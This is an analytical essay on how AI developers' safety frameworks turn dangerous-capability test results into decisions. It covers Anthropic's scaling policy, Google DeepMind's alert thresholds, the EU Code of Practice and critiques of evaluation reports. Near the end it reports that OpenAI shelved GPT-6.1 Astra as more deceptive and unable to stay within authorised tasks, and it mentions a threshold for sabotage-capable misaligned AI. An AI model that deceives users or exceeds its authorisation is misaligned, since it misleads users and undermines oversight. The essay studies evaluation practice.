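Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, requires the company to make a case that a model is safely below each threshold, and sets four criteria for that case. The company must show that it has identified the main ways the model could cause harm, that its tests give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and that researchers with an attacker's resources cannot draw those skills out. It must also forecast whether the results will change before the next round of testing. If it cannot make the case, it must treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

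Anthropic therefore needs every line of evidence to be reassuring, not merely to show no danger, before it can rule out a threshold and use its ordinary safeguards. This amounts to an any-failure rule, because one line that isn't reassuring is enough to require stronger safeguards. The policy is stricter than the any-failure rule for tests in one respect, because an inconclusive result also counts against the model. But it is also looser, because the four criteria apply to the case as a whole, so one alarming score does not defeat the case if Anthropic can explain it convincingly. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the case is good enough.

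The policy doesn't say how unlikely a danger has to be before it counts as ruled out. If the limit were 1 percent, passing two of the fictional tests would be enough if their errors were independent (leaving a 0.5 percent chance of danger), but not if their errors had a correlation of 0.5 (leaving a 1.5 percent chance). A developer who claims to have ruled out a danger is therefore also making a claim about how correlated the tests' errors are.

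### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic applied this standard in May 2025 to two new models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. In the system card that reports their test results, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, where a low score shows that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, where a high score shows that it has crossed one. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually need human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

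The threshold in question was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These were some of the results on biological weapons:

| Test | Preset limit | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the score without the model, significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
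| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Laboratory knowledge benchmark | Human level on all four parts | Three of four | Close to human level |

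Each model crossed at least one limit and stayed below others. Anthropic gave the stronger safeguards only to Opus 4, whereas a strict any-failure rule would have required them for both models and the all-failures rule for neither.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Some outside experts had also reported that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. Anthropic kept the option of removing the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold for requiring them.

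In the planning trial, participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high on average as those without it. This was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule the danger out. That caution was sensible, because each group had only eight to ten people. The average scores were 63 percent with the model and 25 percent without it. If the group without it had averaged 22 percent, the ratio would have been 2.9, which is over the limit.

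The decision on Sonnet 4 was less strict. The model beat the experts on the virology questions with images, but so had the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning scores are now too high to distinguish between models. On both long virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone, where Anthropic's scheme called for additional evaluation. Anthropic said the model was below the rule-in limit, but ruling out a danger depends on the lower limit, which Sonnet 4 had exceeded. Anthropic's other grounds were stronger. Outside experts found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor and clearly weaker than Opus 4, and it helped participants less in the planning trial, though that trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model.

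Some individual tests have their own combination rule. The laboratory benchmark indicates danger only if the model reaches human level on all four parts, which is an all-failures rule. Opus 4 reached that level on three parts but fell well short on the fourth, reading scientific figures, so the overall result was negative. That result alone does not show that the model reached human level on the other three parts.

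### From preset limits to arguments

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which was its threshold for automated AI research. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model had roughly reached the preset limits on the benchmark tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic relied instead on its staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex work, and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought that the model, with current or near-future tools, could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

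The negative evidence overrode the positive evidence, as it does under "believe the negative". There are good reasons to doubt that short benchmark tasks show whether a model can do a job that lasts for months. But the 16 employees' answers were not independent, because they all worked for the same company and probably shared much of their experience of the model. Anthropic also reported that an experimental set of tools had more than doubled the model's performance on one automated test, and a limitation in the usual tools could have misled all 16 people at once.

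Anthropic wrote in its policy updates that ruling the threshold out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which the policy required only for models that had crossed the threshold. This made the decision about the threshold matter less, because Anthropic had taken one of the main precautions either way.

Later that month, Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3 and said that preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than expected. In biology, for example, its models now passed most tests that were quick and easy to run, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available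 by the time they end.

Version 3 also changed the consequences of a positive result. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the first policy had committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors in highly capable models, though it remains free to pause in others. It argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

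In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic says that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks for "strong arguments" about safety instead. How it treats doubt now depends on the danger:

- The threshold for automated AI research counts as crossed if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically sped up AI progress. If Anthropic is unsure, the threshold is not crossed. Under version 2.2, the same doubt would have counted as a crossing.
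- The threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, applies to systems with wide access and some capacity for subterfuge. It is enough that such systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

The first threshold requires a confirmed danger, while the second requires only a plausible one. The July revision also made the first threshold harder to reach. It is not crossed if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if that progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools.

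The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision, based on a Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers. Otherwise, an outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information.

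### Claude Mythos 5.1

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with basic training to make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It gave its more capable model Claude Mythos 5 the same rating, but called that judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but this alone did not meet CB-2 because the model must be able to replace the experts.

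Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 later in 2026. It used automated tests but relied mainly on trials in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model had not shown the strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance that a team would need from a leading specialist.

Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but they thought the verdict depended too much on a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if all three had found that the model gave no meaningful help, up to 63 percent of similar experts could still find that it did, at 95 percent confidence.

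The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences, had understated the model's ability. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on its use of tools and a million tokens, worth about 50 dollars. The reviewers estimated that the humans had received two to ten times the resources. They recommended giving the model a larger budget or showing how its score changed with one. They also criticised Anthropic for not disclosing any third-party assessment of these risks, although it had given outsiders access to a near-final version to study other risks, such as the model acting on its own.

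If the experts can overrule automated tests in a decision like this, adding more tests does little to raise sensitivity. Adding more experts, or a second group working independently, would raise it more than another benchmark would.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company checks for these levels with early-warning evaluations. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, set low enough to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of testing. When a model crosses the threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. In the February 2025 version, internal councils review and approve the response plan.

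An alert therefore starts an investigation and does not by itself require a halt. For example, Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025, reports that the model crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. In a second, stricter stage, Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. It released the model and sped up its work on safeguards.

The framework doesn't specify how many early-warning evaluations must be positive to trigger an alert. If one is enough, the first stage follows the any-failure rule, which would be reasonable even with many false alarms because an alert is far less disruptive than a halt. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added another category, tracked capability levels. These add thresholds to test for, but evaluators still need a rule for combining the results at each one.

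### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, decide in advance which levels they will accept, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

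The code does not prescribe any way of combining test results. A signatory could halt on any failure, require several, or weigh the evidence as a whole, as long as it explains its method and conclusion to the EU's AI Office. The code does require a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including the possibility that tests have understated a model's abilities. In practice, this margin works like a lower cut-off on each test, but it does not determine how many failed tests should lead to a halt.

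The frameworks compare as follows:

| Framework | What triggers a halt or stronger safeguards | What clears a model | Who may set a result aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A finding, on all the evidence, that the model has reached the High or Critical level | A finding that it has not | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
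| Anthropic, version 1.0 | Half of the autonomy tasks, or warning signs of catastrophic misuse | No trigger reached | Anthropic, but only by changing the policy with the board's approval |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Failure to make the case that the model is below a threshold | Meeting all four criteria | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A judgement that the model has crossed a threshold | A judgement that it has not, explained in a published report | The same two people; in some cases also the board and the Trust |
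| Google DeepMind, 2025 | An alert leads to a response plan, and reaching a critical level to safeguards | No alert, or a finding that the model is below the critical level | Internal councils |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Risk that the developer's own criteria do not accept | Risk within those criteria, with a safety margin | The developer, which has to justify its decision to the AI Office |

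Only Anthropic's first policy specifies how many failures trigger a halt. Under all the others, someone can decide that an alarming score does not show danger, so the rule a developer follows in practice depends on how often that happens.

### Do developers explain away positive results?

Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) argues that developers often publish results that look alarming and then declare the model safe without explaining why. The main example is OpenAI's report on its model o3. OpenAI wrote that its models could not yet help novices create known biological threats but were close to being able to. It published results from four biology tests. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI called it nearly saturated, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these scores fell short of danger,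 or what scores would have changed its conclusion.

If matching an expert counts as a positive result, at least three of the four tests were positive, and both the any-failure rule and a majority rule would have led to stronger safeguards. If the nearly saturated test also counts as positive, the all-failures rule would have done so too. OpenAI may have relied on other evidence or used higher cut-offs, but readers can't check cut-offs it did not state.

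Stein-Perlman finds similar gaps at other companies. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model did not consistently help with the hardest steps of making a weapon, but it gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. Stein-Perlman also calls two of Anthropic's limits "absurd", including the one for the planning trial. That limit was five times the score of participants without the model, who scored 25 percent, so reaching it would have required an impossible 125 percent. The system card gives an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.

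Anthropic said of Sonnet 3.7 that the laboratory benchmark was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the benchmark's limit, without mentioning its earlier remark. A developer that discounts a test when the result is bad shouldn't treat the same test as reassuring when the result is good.

The essay also gives evidence that poor testing lowered some of the scores. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. On one set of hacking tests, the score of Meta's model rose from 5 percent to 100 percent when other researchers tested it more thoroughly. Such errors make negative results less trustworthy, which is a problem for a developer who relies on them when discounting positive results.

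A developer that keeps finding reasons to disregard failures when tests disagree is believing the negative, whatever its stated policy. The harm depends on whether it dismisses failures separately or together. Suppose a developer halts on any failure among five independent tests, but wrongly dismisses half of all failures, each for a separate reason. It still catches 92 percent of dangerous models, because most of them fail several tests. If it instead accepts, half the time, a single explanation that covers every failure, it catches only 50 percent. A blanket explanation such as "these tests are all saturated" is therefore more dangerous than a specific objection to one score.

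Developers can reasonably reply, however, that a saturated test has low specificity, because capable models score above its limit whether or not they are dangerous. If a test flags 95 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of harmless ones, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 and raises the probability of danger from 10 to 10.5 percent. Halting every model that fails such a test would mean halting nearly all models. Anthropic's approach is consistent with this reply. It has observed that quick biology tests no longer show whether the risk is high, and it decided to discount the virology questions that even an older model had answered better than experts.

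But the reply only makes the positive result uninformative. The model may still be dangerous, and the developer has lost a test that could have helped to clear it. If a model passes all five fictional tests, the chance that it is dangerous is 0.006 percent. If the developer discards two tests as saturated and the model passes the other three, the chance is 0.12 percent, 20 times as high. A developer that discards most of its suite may no longer be able to rule out the danger. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would have required stronger safeguards in that case.

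A commenter on the essay defended high limits, arguing that current tests leave out much of what makes a model useful in real work, such as long-term memory. The commenter also said this made it hard to see why Anthropic would consider Opus 4 possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 not. Only differences between the two models on tests that were not saturated could explain this. The models did differ in the planning trial and the experts' judgements, but Anthropic did not say in advance how large the differences had to be.

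The criticism is therefore strongest when a developer has not said beforehand which tests can still count as evidence of danger. A developer that lists the saturated tests before it sees the results, and doesn't treat them as reassuring either, is correcting for low specificity. But if it finds out that a test is saturated only after the model fails it, outsiders can't tell a correction from an excuse. The Opus 4 decision shows that mixed results can lead to stronger safeguards, though OpenAI and Anthropic have also cleared models despite evidence that their critics could reasonably call positive for danger.

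### GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results stopped a release in September 2026. "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

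The concern with the Astra model that OpenAI assessed in August was an ability to attack software, whereas the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour. Restricting who may use a model does less to address this kind of behaviour, because a deceptive model can mislead well-meaning users too.

The public accounts describe two kinds of problem but don't give the number of tests OpenAI ran or the number the model failed. OpenAI may have acted on one serious failure or on a pattern across many tests, so its decision is compatible with the any-failure rule, a rule based on the number of failures, or an overall judgement.
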